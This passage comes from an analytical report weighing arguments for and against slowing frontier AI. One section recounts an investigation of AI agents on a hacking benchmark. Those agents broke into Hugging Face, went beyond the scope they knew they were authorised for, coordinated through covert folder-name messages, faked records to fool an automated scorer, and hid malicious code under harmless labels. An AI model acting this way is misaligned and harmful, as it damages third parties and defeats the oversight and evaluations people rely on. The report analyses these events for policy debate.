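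### The comparison with jets

LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. In June 2023, he compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then because nobody had built a turbojet, but engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants a complete proof of safety before research begins. Engineers usually learn how a machine fails by building and testing it. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was similar.

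But the history of jets includes slowdowns. After two crashes in early 1954, the British authorities grounded the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, while investigators looked for the cause. The Comet did not return to regular passenger service until 1958, with a new design. Other airliners kept flying, so this was more like one company pausing for a known fault than a coordinated slowdown. But a public authority ordered the pause, and LeCun's own claim depends on somebody setting proper standards.

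The comparison also assumes that people can survive the early failures and learn from them. An air crash kills the people on board but leaves wreckage that others can examine. People who fear losing control of AI think the first serious failure might leave nobody able to correct it. LeCun's answer has to be that progress will be gradual, so the first failures will be small.

### What the agents did at Hugging Face

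The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best available test of LeCun's view, because outsiders examined it in detail. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents and that they were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He blamed OpenAI's sandboxes, which he called leaky and horribly designed.

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. An unreleased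 research model ran about 95% of the agents that joined the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran the rest.

The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed that a shared store of software packages let them see what other agents were doing. On 8 July one agent asked for help through the names of folders in that store. Others answered, and about 1,200 agents eventually sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

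The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they believed a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them for getting the flag the wrong way. They spent days looking for a way to fool this scorer, though OpenAI ran no such check and they could have submitted their answers and passed.

Some of the agents thought that Hugging Face might hold useful clues. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet, and the next day it found a way to read files on the company's servers by uploading a malicious dataset. About 700 agents joined the attack. Investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed interest in the scorer. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer or get access to it, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of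 other agents' attempts.

Much of this supports LeCun. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, and connected them through a store that was never meant to keep users apart. It had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against hacking for the test, and Wijk and colleagues think such filters would probably have blocked many of the actions. Agents had obtained administrator access to the same store in June, and their heavy use of it caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, replaced the store and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Their apparent aim throughout was to get a passing score, and there was no sign that they sought independence or power over people.

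His claim that the agents did "exactly" what OpenAI had asked is wrong, though. OpenAI had told each agent to use only the specified weakness, and the agents understood this. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined in.

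A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and did not take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. These agents had the same kind of task and the same poor sandbox as the others, so neither the request nor the sandbox fully explains what the others did.

The agents also did things that helped them very little with their own tasks. Some risked failing so that others could learn from the result. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records the investigators examined contained faked commands, mostly small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. In the few cases where an agent considered alerting a human, it didn't.

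LeCun's statement is easier to defend if "asked" means "rewarded". An agent whose training rewards high scores may learn to pursue them by any available route, regardless of its written instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, the company would have a harder problem than an insecure sandbox, because a better sandbox limits what the agent can reach but does not make it follow its instructions.

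The investigation has large gaps. The researchers had too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that the model made errors and tended to describe the agents too charitably. They also did not examine whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### The same events as Hinton and Bengio see them

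Hinton explains agents' behavior much as LeCun does, saying their main concern is "to achieve whatever goal you give them" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). LeCun finds this reassuring because people choose the goals and can build better barriers, but Hinton finds it alarming because an agent works out its own subgoals, which may include removing people who are in the way.

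His example is an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent one might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live better. But Hinton thinks even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control, because that is how to get things done.

The Hugging Face agents are a small, real example of harmful subgoals. Nobody told them to attack the company. They chose to because they thought it might help them pass a test. Hinton overstated one point when he said the agents had conspired to hide what they did from human researchers. Wijk and colleagues found that the faked records were meant for the automated scorer, and that agents rarely reasoned about evading people. The clearest exceptions included malicious code that agents submitted to Hugging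 Face under harmless-looking labels.

In *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), Yoshua Bengio called the recent incidents a real-world preview of losing control of AI. The Korea Times reported in *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that he also wants guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms. One of the investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last.

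OpenAI lost control of where its agents went and what they attacked, but it did not lose the ability to stop them. Most of the leading agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The break-in is therefore strong evidence that agents will cross boundaries they recognise, but weak evidence that they could resist people who try to shut them down. LeCun's claim that today's AI can't take over the world is much better supported than his claim that the incidents give no reason for concern.

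A position between LeCun's and Bengio's is possible. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, a 2026 essay by Archer and Nobel Suhendra, rejects the idea of rogue AI but says these systems still pose risks. Hinton's proposal is also more moderate than his warnings might suggest. He told The Atlantic that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes, and he wants government to have independent evaluators test models. LeCun could accept some testing and still believe that extinction is science fiction, since he thinks many laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

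### His forecasts and the models of 2026

LeCun's low estimate of the danger depends on what he expects language models to be able to do. At the French technology fair VivaTech in June, he called them useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding, but said that "there is simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through them. In a speech to the United Nations' Open Source Week, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he said that nobody would build human-level AI in the next two or three years. At Brown, he said that at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to it.

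As of 2026, those dates haven't arrived, so these forecasts can't be checked yet, but his earlier record gives some reason for doubt. Longterm Wiki's *Yann LeCun*, a profile that tracks his predictions, credits him with good long-term intuitions about AI design but finds that he tends to underestimate what language models will soon do. In January 2022, he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a future "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering questions like that correctly.

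The July agents complicate his claim that agents can't predict the outcome of their actions, because they could predict consequences well enough to do damage, though not reliably. One of them considered planting code that might have helped it trick the scorer. It dropped the plan after estimating that the code would help in fewer than 5% of cases and that the risk of ruining its own submission was possibly more than 20%. Agents also divided work into teams, handed unfinished projects to successors and signed messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. But they confidently predicted waves of computer resets that never came, and their whole campaign was based on a mistaken belief about the scorer.

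All of this was software work, which LeCun treats as an exception. He told the UN audience that language models are smart only in coding and mathematics, where they can "invent new things a little bit". He explains that a computer can automatically check whether a program works or a theorem is correct, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the successful ones. He thinks self-improvement hardly applies outside those two fields. Models' large advances in mathematics and programming don't contradict this, although "a little bit" now looks far too modest.

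The exception is a serious problem for his case, because AI research consists largely of programming and mathematics. AI systems that are superhuman only in those fields might still greatly speed up research that improves AI in every other field. LeCun could answer that good research also requires choosing which ideas to pursue, and that no computer can check those choices quickly. Progress would then stay fairly gradual. But if he is wrong, his exception covers the process that Amodei fears most, and the argument that superhuman AI can't appear suddenly becomes much weaker.

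Evidence from outside the two fields is less clear. Ma notes that in September Anthropic said Claude had helped discover an enzyme system with properties similar to those of the gene-editing technology CRISPR. That would be more than reproducing known facts. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research in Copenhagen, has said the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. LeCun seems right about the physical world so far. He points out that AI systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has a domestic robot.

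LeCun has a financial interest in the question, since AMI Labs raised more than $1 billion on the premise that the industry needs a different approach. But, as Semafor noted, he has doubted that language models lead to superintelligence since ChatGPT appeared, well before he founded the company. That interest might even favour a slowdown, because a limit on only the largest language models would give AMI Labs time to catch up.

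Other researchers, including Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, share part of LeCun's scepticism. In an interview with Libération (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), Jordan called superintelligence a science-fiction term and said that making such ideas the dominant topic of public debate is very harmful.

### Warnings as a way to ban open weights

LeCun also objects to the warnings because he thinks they are meant to restrict open source. In June he said at VivaTech that companies like Anthropic are "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". He considered it arrogant to think that only a few people are capable of controlling AI.

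He told the UN audience that he considers this so dangerous because nearly all the information people receive will soon come through AI assistants, and every assistant is biased in some way. If a handful of American and Chinese companies own them all, he said, those companies will shape culture and politics everywhere. He compared limiting access to AI for security reasons to limiting the printing press in the 15th century, and called it "medieval obscurantism".

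His alternative is Project Tapestry, in which countries, universities and companies would train one open model together. Each participant would keep its own data and train on its own computers, then share only the resulting weights. Anyone could then adapt the model for local use. LeCun thinks the shared model could outperform proprietary ones. He therefore wants more developers at the frontier, and he would consider consolidation a loss even if the remaining company were careful.

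On 22 November LeCun reposted a video of Amodei testifying to Congress, and wrote that Amodei had been exaggerating AI's dangers since GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in order to outlaw open models and keep control for himself. In the comments he described the circle around Amodei as a messianic cult, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). The video, which was more than three years old, showed a Senate hearing of July 2023. Amodei said there that a company can monitor a model it controls and withdraw a user's access, but can do neither once it has released the model openly.

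The GPT-2 episode gives LeCun some support. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, at first released only a smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. When researchers at Cornell later tested how credible readers found the output, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72. Withholding the full model at that stage had therefore prevented very little. But one exaggerated warning about a weak model doesn't show whether a warning about a much stronger one is also exaggerated.

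Amodei rejects the accusation. He wrote in July that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). But if the most capable models all have dangerous capabilities, a rule against releasing such models openly would leave the best ones in the hands of a few companies, which is much of what LeCun fears. Anthropic was also the most prominent company that did not sign an industry letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights.

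LeCun's claim about motives is harder to believe, partly because he also told Forlini that Amodei is "completely deluded", which would mean Amodei believes his own warnings and isn't inventing them to gain control. LeCun also called the warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable for the AI industry. A cynical company could still accept that damage in exchange for rules that hurt its rivals, but LeCun offers little evidence that any company is doing this, and proving it wouldn't settle whether the danger is real.

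LeCun applies his principle consistently. When the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models in June, he condemned the restriction, even though it hurt a company he dislikes. Kitson quotes him as saying, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

### What might change his mind

LeCun opposes slowing down because he believes AI poses no danger that would justify it, and that reason would still apply if he had no rivals. If that is his only reason, he should change his mind if he learns of such a danger.

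LeCun doesn't seem to have said publicly what evidence would persuade him, but some of his claims could prove wrong in ways anyone could observe. Language models might show the inventiveness in biology or business strategy that he now says they have only in coding and mathematics. An AI that automates research might improve across many fields within months, which would contradict his belief in gradual progress. Or agents might break out of a sandbox that independent security experts had judged secure.

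There is already some evidence on the last test. Ma reports that in September OpenAI disclosed further hacks by its agents, including some that took place after it had added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. LeCun could reply that the new safeguards were also bad, and he might be right. But if every escape counts only as proof of a bad sandbox, no escape could count against his view. To make the claim testable, he would have to say in advance what a good sandbox looks like.

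If LeCun changed his mind about risk, he would not necessarily accept everything that Amodei wants. He would still fear a few companies controlling the world's information, and he would probably still resist a ban on open weights. But he would lose most of his case against limiting how quickly all developers train stronger models.

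## Accelerationist founders: delay itself does harm

Accelerationists who came to see AI as dangerous would still have a case for speed, whereas LeCun would lose most of his. They believe that faster technological progress is good in itself or for its results, so they think a delay does harm even when it also prevents some. Jensen Huang, who was no longer Nvidia's chief executive by 19 November according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wanted companies to run at full speed except when a product was unsafe. Some accelerationists don't make an exception even for unsafe products.

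Five founders have set out this view at length: the physicist Guillaume Verdon, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the three founders of the company Mechanize. None of them heads a frontier developer. Their main texts predate the calls of July to September 2026, so any view of Amodei's plan drawn from those texts is an inference.

### Verdon's argument from physics

Guillaume Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google before he founded Extropic, which designs chips meant to run AI on much less energy. Under the online name Beff Jezos, he set out the principles of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, with a co-author known as bayeslord. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has produced many of the people who worry about AI.

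Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A plant, for example, captures free energy from sunlight, uses it to live and grow, and gives off heat. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb and give off more of that energy, which he called dissipative adaptation. Jezos and bayeslord think this tendency explains why living things multiply and why intelligence evolved, since intelligent organisms are better at finding resources. They treat companies and states as larger organisms, and capitalism as a way of moving resources to the ones that use them best. They expect the same tendency to produce bigger and smarter civilisations that capture energy far beyond Earth.

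Then they turn this prediction into a goal. They say people should speed up the process, and so follow what the two men call the "will of the universe".

The physics supports less than they need. They rely on a theorem, due largely to the physicist Gavin Crooks, that compares the chance of a small process running one way with the chance of it running exactly backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(D/kT)

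Here *D* is the energy the process dissipates, *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant. A process that dissipates 1 *kT* is about 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, and one that dissipates 10 *kT* is about 22,000 times as likely. So processes that give off a lot of heat are hard to undo, but this applies to wildfires as well as cities. England's own formula for comparing how likely different futures are also includes how easily matter can reach each one.

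Thermodynamics also describes the direction of change, not its speed. At room temperature, it favours graphite over diamond, but diamonds turn into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. This weakens the movement's case, because its main advice is about speed. Even if physics favours a vast, energy-intensive civilisation, people could get there by Amodei's slower route.

### From what happens to what people should do

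Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that anyone should help it come true. A reader who commented on the essay made this point with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines. The doctor explains that the universe wants her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. The doctor may be right about the chemistry, but hardly anyone would agree that she should go untreated.

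Verdon later gave a fuller defence in an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu and two documentary makers at a conference in Berkeley. Hsu's podcast, Manifold, published it in early July 2026 as *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He argued that pleasure and pain are only noisy signals of whether an organism is likely to survive. He would rather measure survival and captured energy directly, because physicists can define them without reference to human beings. He compared critics who find this too inhuman to people who shouted at Galileo for moving the Earth from the centre of the universe.

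But being easy to measure doesn't make something worth having. A doctor can measure a patient's weight more exactly than their health, and would still be wrong to maximise weight. Galileo's evidence changed what people believed about the planets, but no similar observation could show that energy use matters more than suffering. Verdon could fairly reply that every moral theory has to start from something it can't prove, but then physics doesn't support his starting point any more than it supports anyone else's.

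In practice, he often appeals to ordinary human values. He told Hsu that AI could lengthen lives, improve health and raise everyone's quality of life. Those are good reasons to want AI, and they don't depend on England's work on thermodynamics.

Verdon also said he wants to maximise how long civilisation lasts. This is a different goal from using as much energy as possible, because a civilisation could grow very fast and then destroy itself. Someone who wants civilisation to last should favour speed only when it improves the odds of survival, and should welcome a slowdown that prevents a collapse. Verdon thinks speed does help, because a stagnant civilisation can't adapt. His example is an Earth that held back its technology and then had no defence against an asteroid. But asteroids that dangerous are so rare that the example is an argument against a very long halt, and hardly one against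 a delay of a year or two.

His idea of survival also needn't include human beings. Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Verdon considers himself a post-humanist. He still wants people and machines to live together, and he told Hsu that humans might improve their genes or merge with AI. But a leader who regarded intelligent machines as worthy successors would count human extinction as a smaller loss than most people would. Such a leader would put the danger *d* lower in the payoff table from the start of this report, even if he agreed with Amodei about what was likely to happen.

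### Why he defends variety

Another strand of e/acc has a better scientific basis. The biologist Ronald Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose that half of an industry's output comes from companies that stay the same size and half from companies that grow by 20% a year. Average growth is 10% in the first year and about 10.9% in the second, because the faster companies then make up a larger share of output. If every company had grown by 10%, the average would have stayed at 10%.

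Jezos and bayeslord conclude that central planners slow progress by making everyone do the same thing. This is a reasonable argument for letting many developers try different methods, but a weaker one for making all of them go faster. It would also count against a monopoly, even one that worked quickly.

Hsu told Verdon that worried people would accept as much variety as possible if someone kept the risk of a disaster for humanity very low. Verdon answered that "you can't make that trade", because great inventions also come from rare, unpredictable events. He compared accelerationists to investors who take calculated risks and grow rich while more cautious people keep their money safe and gain nothing.

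The comparison depends on the word "calculated". An investor who repeatedly bets everything on a coin toss, tripling the money on heads and losing it all on tails, gains an average of 50% per bet but has only 1 chance in 1,024 of having any money left after ten bets. Sensible investors take favourable risks but avoid the ones that would ruin them. Fisher's mathematics has the same limit, since a company's failure can contribute to selection only if other companies survive it.

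### What Verdon thinks of a pause

John Greer, one of the documentary makers, asked Verdon whether he would want China to continue or stop frontier development if America stopped. Verdon said that even if the two countries made a deal, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because there was too much to gain. He didn't say what he would want if both countries kept the deal.

He used to want no central government control at all. He now thinks some balance is important and that there may be a place for some regulation of AI, but he considers all current proposals badly aimed. He thinks no regulation is best "for now", until people understand how the technology works, while Amodei considers the same lack of understanding a reason to slow down.

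He is more definite about a world without rivals, which he fears. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is one company or country having far more capable AI than everyone else, because it could then dominate them. He sees a world government with a single powerful AI as the worst outcome, and said he would rather die than let it happen. He thinks even Elon Musk, whom he admires, should have competitors. Like Zuckerberg, he rejects the no-rivals scenario itself.

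If he did find himself without rivals, he would lose some of his reasons for speed. His slogan "accelerate or die" is partly based on his expectation that those who slow down will lose out to those who don't. But he would still hope for longer lives and a larger civilisation, which he would see as reasons to keep moving fast. He wants more open source, so he might well give away the technology to create rivals.

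His fear of world government is also a weaker objection to Amodei's plan than to a permanent ban. Hsu argued in the interview that controlling AI would require power over the whole planet, because even Singapore could win if it carried on alone, and Verdon added that it would mean watching every person in a basement. That might be true of a permanent ban on all AI research. But training a frontier model takes enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a basement computer, so a temporary agreement covering only frontier models could be enforced without watching basements.

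Verdon, who considers the danger low, said in the interview that today's AI systems have little or no interest in their own survival. They start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man with no lasting memory in the film *Memento*. Within days of the interview's publication, OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face. He may have been right about their motives, but if so, their lack of interest in survival did not prevent the attack.

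Other people who want fast progress have reached a different conclusion. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up his case as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If racing makes a serious accident likely, and an accident would lead governments to shut development down for years, someone who cares about how far AI gets by 2040 might prefer to go more slowly in 2026. This argument is compatible with Verdon's values, but he seems to reject it because he expects controls, once in place, to stay and to attract people who want power.

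### Andreessen: any slowing costs lives

The investor Marc Andreessen helped write Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape and then the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Pethokoukis notes in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. His firm has invested in AI developers, including Musk's xAI. That gives him influence and a financial interest, but he doesn't decide when a laboratory trains its next model.

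Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published on 16 October, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". He argued that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, and he expected AI to prevent deaths from car crashes and pandemics too.

By Andreessen's reasoning, if an AI system would lead to a cure next year and someone holds it back until the year after, people die in between who would have lived. A company with no rivals would cause the same deaths by waiting, or more, because patients would have nobody else to turn to. The reasoning therefore implies that even a monopolist should hurry.

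Critics objected at once. Fortune (2023) questioned whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. 404 Media also accused Andreessen of attacking a straw man. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) thought he went too far near the end of the 5,221-word text.

The straw man charge is less convincing now. The models that write software also help with biology, so Amodei's plan would probably delay some cures, and he doesn't deny this. He opened his September essay by recalling that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself had survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still asks for a slower pace.

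Fortune's other question remains a good one, because a delay causes a net loss of life only if the thing delayed does more good than harm. In 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence. The application was still pending when doctors in Europe and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, so her delay spared many American children. Delays to good medicines have killed people too. Judging a delay therefore requires comparing the harm it does with the harm it prevents, and Andreessen rules out that comparison in advance by writing "any."

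He had already given part of his answer in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, because AI is mathematics and code that people write and control, without the motives that evolution gave living creatures. If the risk is zero, nothing offsets the lives lost by waiting, and "any" makes sense. But the agents at Hugging Face needed no such motives to attack a company, and AI could also kill people through accidents or misuse. A small chance of a very large disaster could outweigh the deaths from a short delay.

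In the same essay, Andreessen called Chinese domination of AI the greatest risk of all, and wanted America and its allies to go as fast as possible to prevent it. That reason for speed would disappear if America had no competitors, but the manifesto's claim about lives would remain. In the manifesto, he accepts no condition under which slowing would be right.

### Mechanize: nobody can prevent it, and nobody should want to

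Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil came to accelerationism from research on AI progress. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit Besiroglu co-founded in 2022 that studies trends in AI. In 2025 they started Mechanize, which aims to fully automate the economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, responded by calling Besiroglu a traitor.

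Mechanize sells AI developers simulated tasks for training and testing their models. Its customers include leading laboratories, according to a notice on the Manifold page, so its three founders work closer to the frontier than the others discussed here. They can help models improve faster, but their customers decide when to train. Although the founders want speed, the company apparently sells safety work too, since the notice also offered $500,000 a year for an engineer to build tests that detect misaligned behaviour.

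In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation is inevitable, which would make trying to prevent it futile. They also argue that it is desirable, so people should bring it about sooner. If they are right about that, slowing it down is wrong.

Their evidence for inevitability is that people tend to invent things as soon as they can. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers at the patent office for nearly identical telephones. The Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials, as Europeans did, despite having no contact with Europe. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers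 people put in its way.

They argue that bans fail when a technology offers a quick, large benefit that nothing else can provide. Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries in the early 19th century, America's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years, and nuclear weapons spread despite international efforts to stop them. They explain the counterexamples by the absence of such a benefit. Many countries restricted nuclear power, but they could use coal and gas instead. Nobody has cloned a human being, but cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage.

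These examples show that a complete ban on advanced AI would be very hard to maintain, but not that a delay is impossible. The three men concede that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". Amodei wants only a delay, and by their own account even the failed controls on encryption lasted for up to five years. Nuclear weapons are also a less discouraging example than they suggest. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

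The inevitability argument also depends on rivals. If Hall had kept his discovery to himself in 1886, the world would still have had Héroult's. But if Hall had been the only chemist working on aluminium, everyone would have had to wait for him. A developer with no rivals is in that second situation, so it couldn't excuse its speed by saying that somebody else would build the system anyway.

The founders' choice of career implies that the timing of automation can be changed. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to start it, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If a start-up can speed up automation, a government or a large developer can presumably delay it.

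Drago (2025), in *Technocalvinism*, rejects the idea that technology's whole path is fixed. He thinks people can speed up some technologies relative to others, an approach called differential development. For example, a country might put more money into tools that help workers and less into systems that replace them. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated this argument. In their example, someone can give a cleaner a better vacuum or build a robot that cleans a room alone. Because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with no cleaners, Barnett and colleagues expect robots to eventually replace cleaners. They may be right about the eventual outcome, but Drago's approach could still affect which systems arrive first and how well people have prepared for them.

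Kulveit replied that the essay ignores how humanity's ability to coordinate might change. People coordinate badly now, he argued, but a civilisation that got better at it could choose which technologies to develop. Past failures to coordinate are some evidence about the future, but not conclusive evidence. Barnett and colleagues would probably answer that AI's economic advantages are larger than any that countries have ever agreed to give up.

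### The benefit argument

Their case for wanting automation sooner is much shorter. They expect it to produce great material wealth and medical cures that could add many years to billions of people's lives. They say it might also end chronic pain and let people feel more joy than they can today. They acknowledge the wish to keep human work valuable for as long as possible but call it misguided, because they think automation's benefits will "likely far exceed the costs".

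This argument applies even without rivals, because if every year of waiting keeps cures from people who need them, it does so whether there are ten developers or one. The argument resembles Andreessen's claim about lives lost to delay but covers much more than medicine.

This is also the least supported part of the essay. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who largely agrees that technology shapes societies, pointed out that the founders argue at length that full automation is inevitable, but spend only a paragraph and a half on why the result will be good, listing possibilities without evidence. The criticism is fair, because the essay doesn't explain why a good outcome is likelier than a bad one. Full automation could make cures cheap and still leave most people with no wages and little political power, depending on who owned the machines.

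The founders' confidence seems to come from their other beliefs. In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz reviewed a podcast in which they explained their thinking, and concluded that starting the company made sense given what they believed. They thought that AI able to do everything people can was still relatively far off, that the safety problems would be remarkably easy, and that faster development wouldn't make those problems harder. He thinks these beliefs are wrong, and also objects that the founders don't mind some outcomes that he minds very much.

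The case for hurrying depends mostly on the belief that extra time wouldn't make AI safer. If that's true, waiting only postpones the benefits, and a careful company with no rivals should hurry. But if a year of research would noticeably improve the chance of getting cures at all, wanting to help sick people is a reason to wait. Amodei and the founders of Mechanize want many of the same things from AI, but they disagree about what researchers could do with the extra time.

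Barnett and colleagues state no condition under which they would slow down. But they compare costs and benefits, and qualify their conclusion with "likely", so evidence that speed was making a disaster more probable ought to matter to them. Andreessen makes no allowance for such evidence when he writes of "any deceleration".

Of the people who control a frontier developer, Musk may be the closest to this outlook. Verdon told Hsu that Musk had gone "fully all in" on e/acc in his plans for SpaceX, which include vast numbers of satellites to capture the Sun's energy. Yet in September Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down. If Verdon is right about him, an owner can want civilisation to use as much energy as possible and still support a temporary slowdown.

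## Chinese laboratory heads: development comes first

Gao Wen, like Marc Andreessen, puts development first, but he names some systems he would restrict, while Andreessen allows no exceptions. Gao directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI. On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". According to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in the South China Morning Post, he said that nobody should hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another".

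Gao runs a research institute and advises the government, so he doesn't speak for the leaders of the companies that build China's best-known models. These include Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, and the heads of Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax.

### The Hong Kong panel

Gao would restrict only systems that can go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. That exception could be broad, since an AI that does the research for its own successor might well fit either description. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that much of the discussion was about this kind of self-improvement. Gao and Amodei may therefore worry about many of the same systems, but Amodei wants to limit the rate of progress before anyone builds them, while Gao would let progress continue and restrict the systems themselves.

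Xue Lan, the panel's moderator and dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, warned that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. If he is right, a regulator who follows Gao's rule will sometimes act too late, because nobody will recognise a dangerous system until it has broken its limits. The regulator could also restrict systems that come close to the limits, but the wider that margin, the more the rule would resemble a limit on progress.

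Another speaker, Gong Ke, runs the Chinese Institute for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Strategies. In his view, evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, not powerful figures with vested interests. He described AI as an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature, and compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside innovation. He also wants the law to require companies to report AI incidents.

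Like LeCun's comparison with jets, Gong's example supports more restraint than it may seem to. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it, which usually takes years. Amodei's November essay asked for less. Faisal reports that he proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company deploys new AI capabilities, and a US safety body with the power to block unsafe jumps. China itself requires AI models to pass government safety and content reviews before release, though the rules don't cover later changes (Hajdari, 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). Taking aviation as a model means accepting that safety can delay a product. Gong seems to object mainly to a few chief executives choosing the length of the delay.

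Some speakers at the forum stressed restraint. Harry Shum, who chairs the council of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, said the question about AI had shifted from what it can do to what it should do. He wanted clear laws and responsibilities, according to Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026).

The panellists also thought China and the United States could cooperate on safety. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. Gong wants them to agree on what counts as an accident and which incidents to report. Kanchwala says the status of both projects is unclear, and senior officials from the two countries apparently held no follow-up meeting at November's APEC summit in Shenzhen. The panellists' position is close to that of Zuckerberg, who will also coordinate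 on safety checks but not on speed.

### What company heads have said

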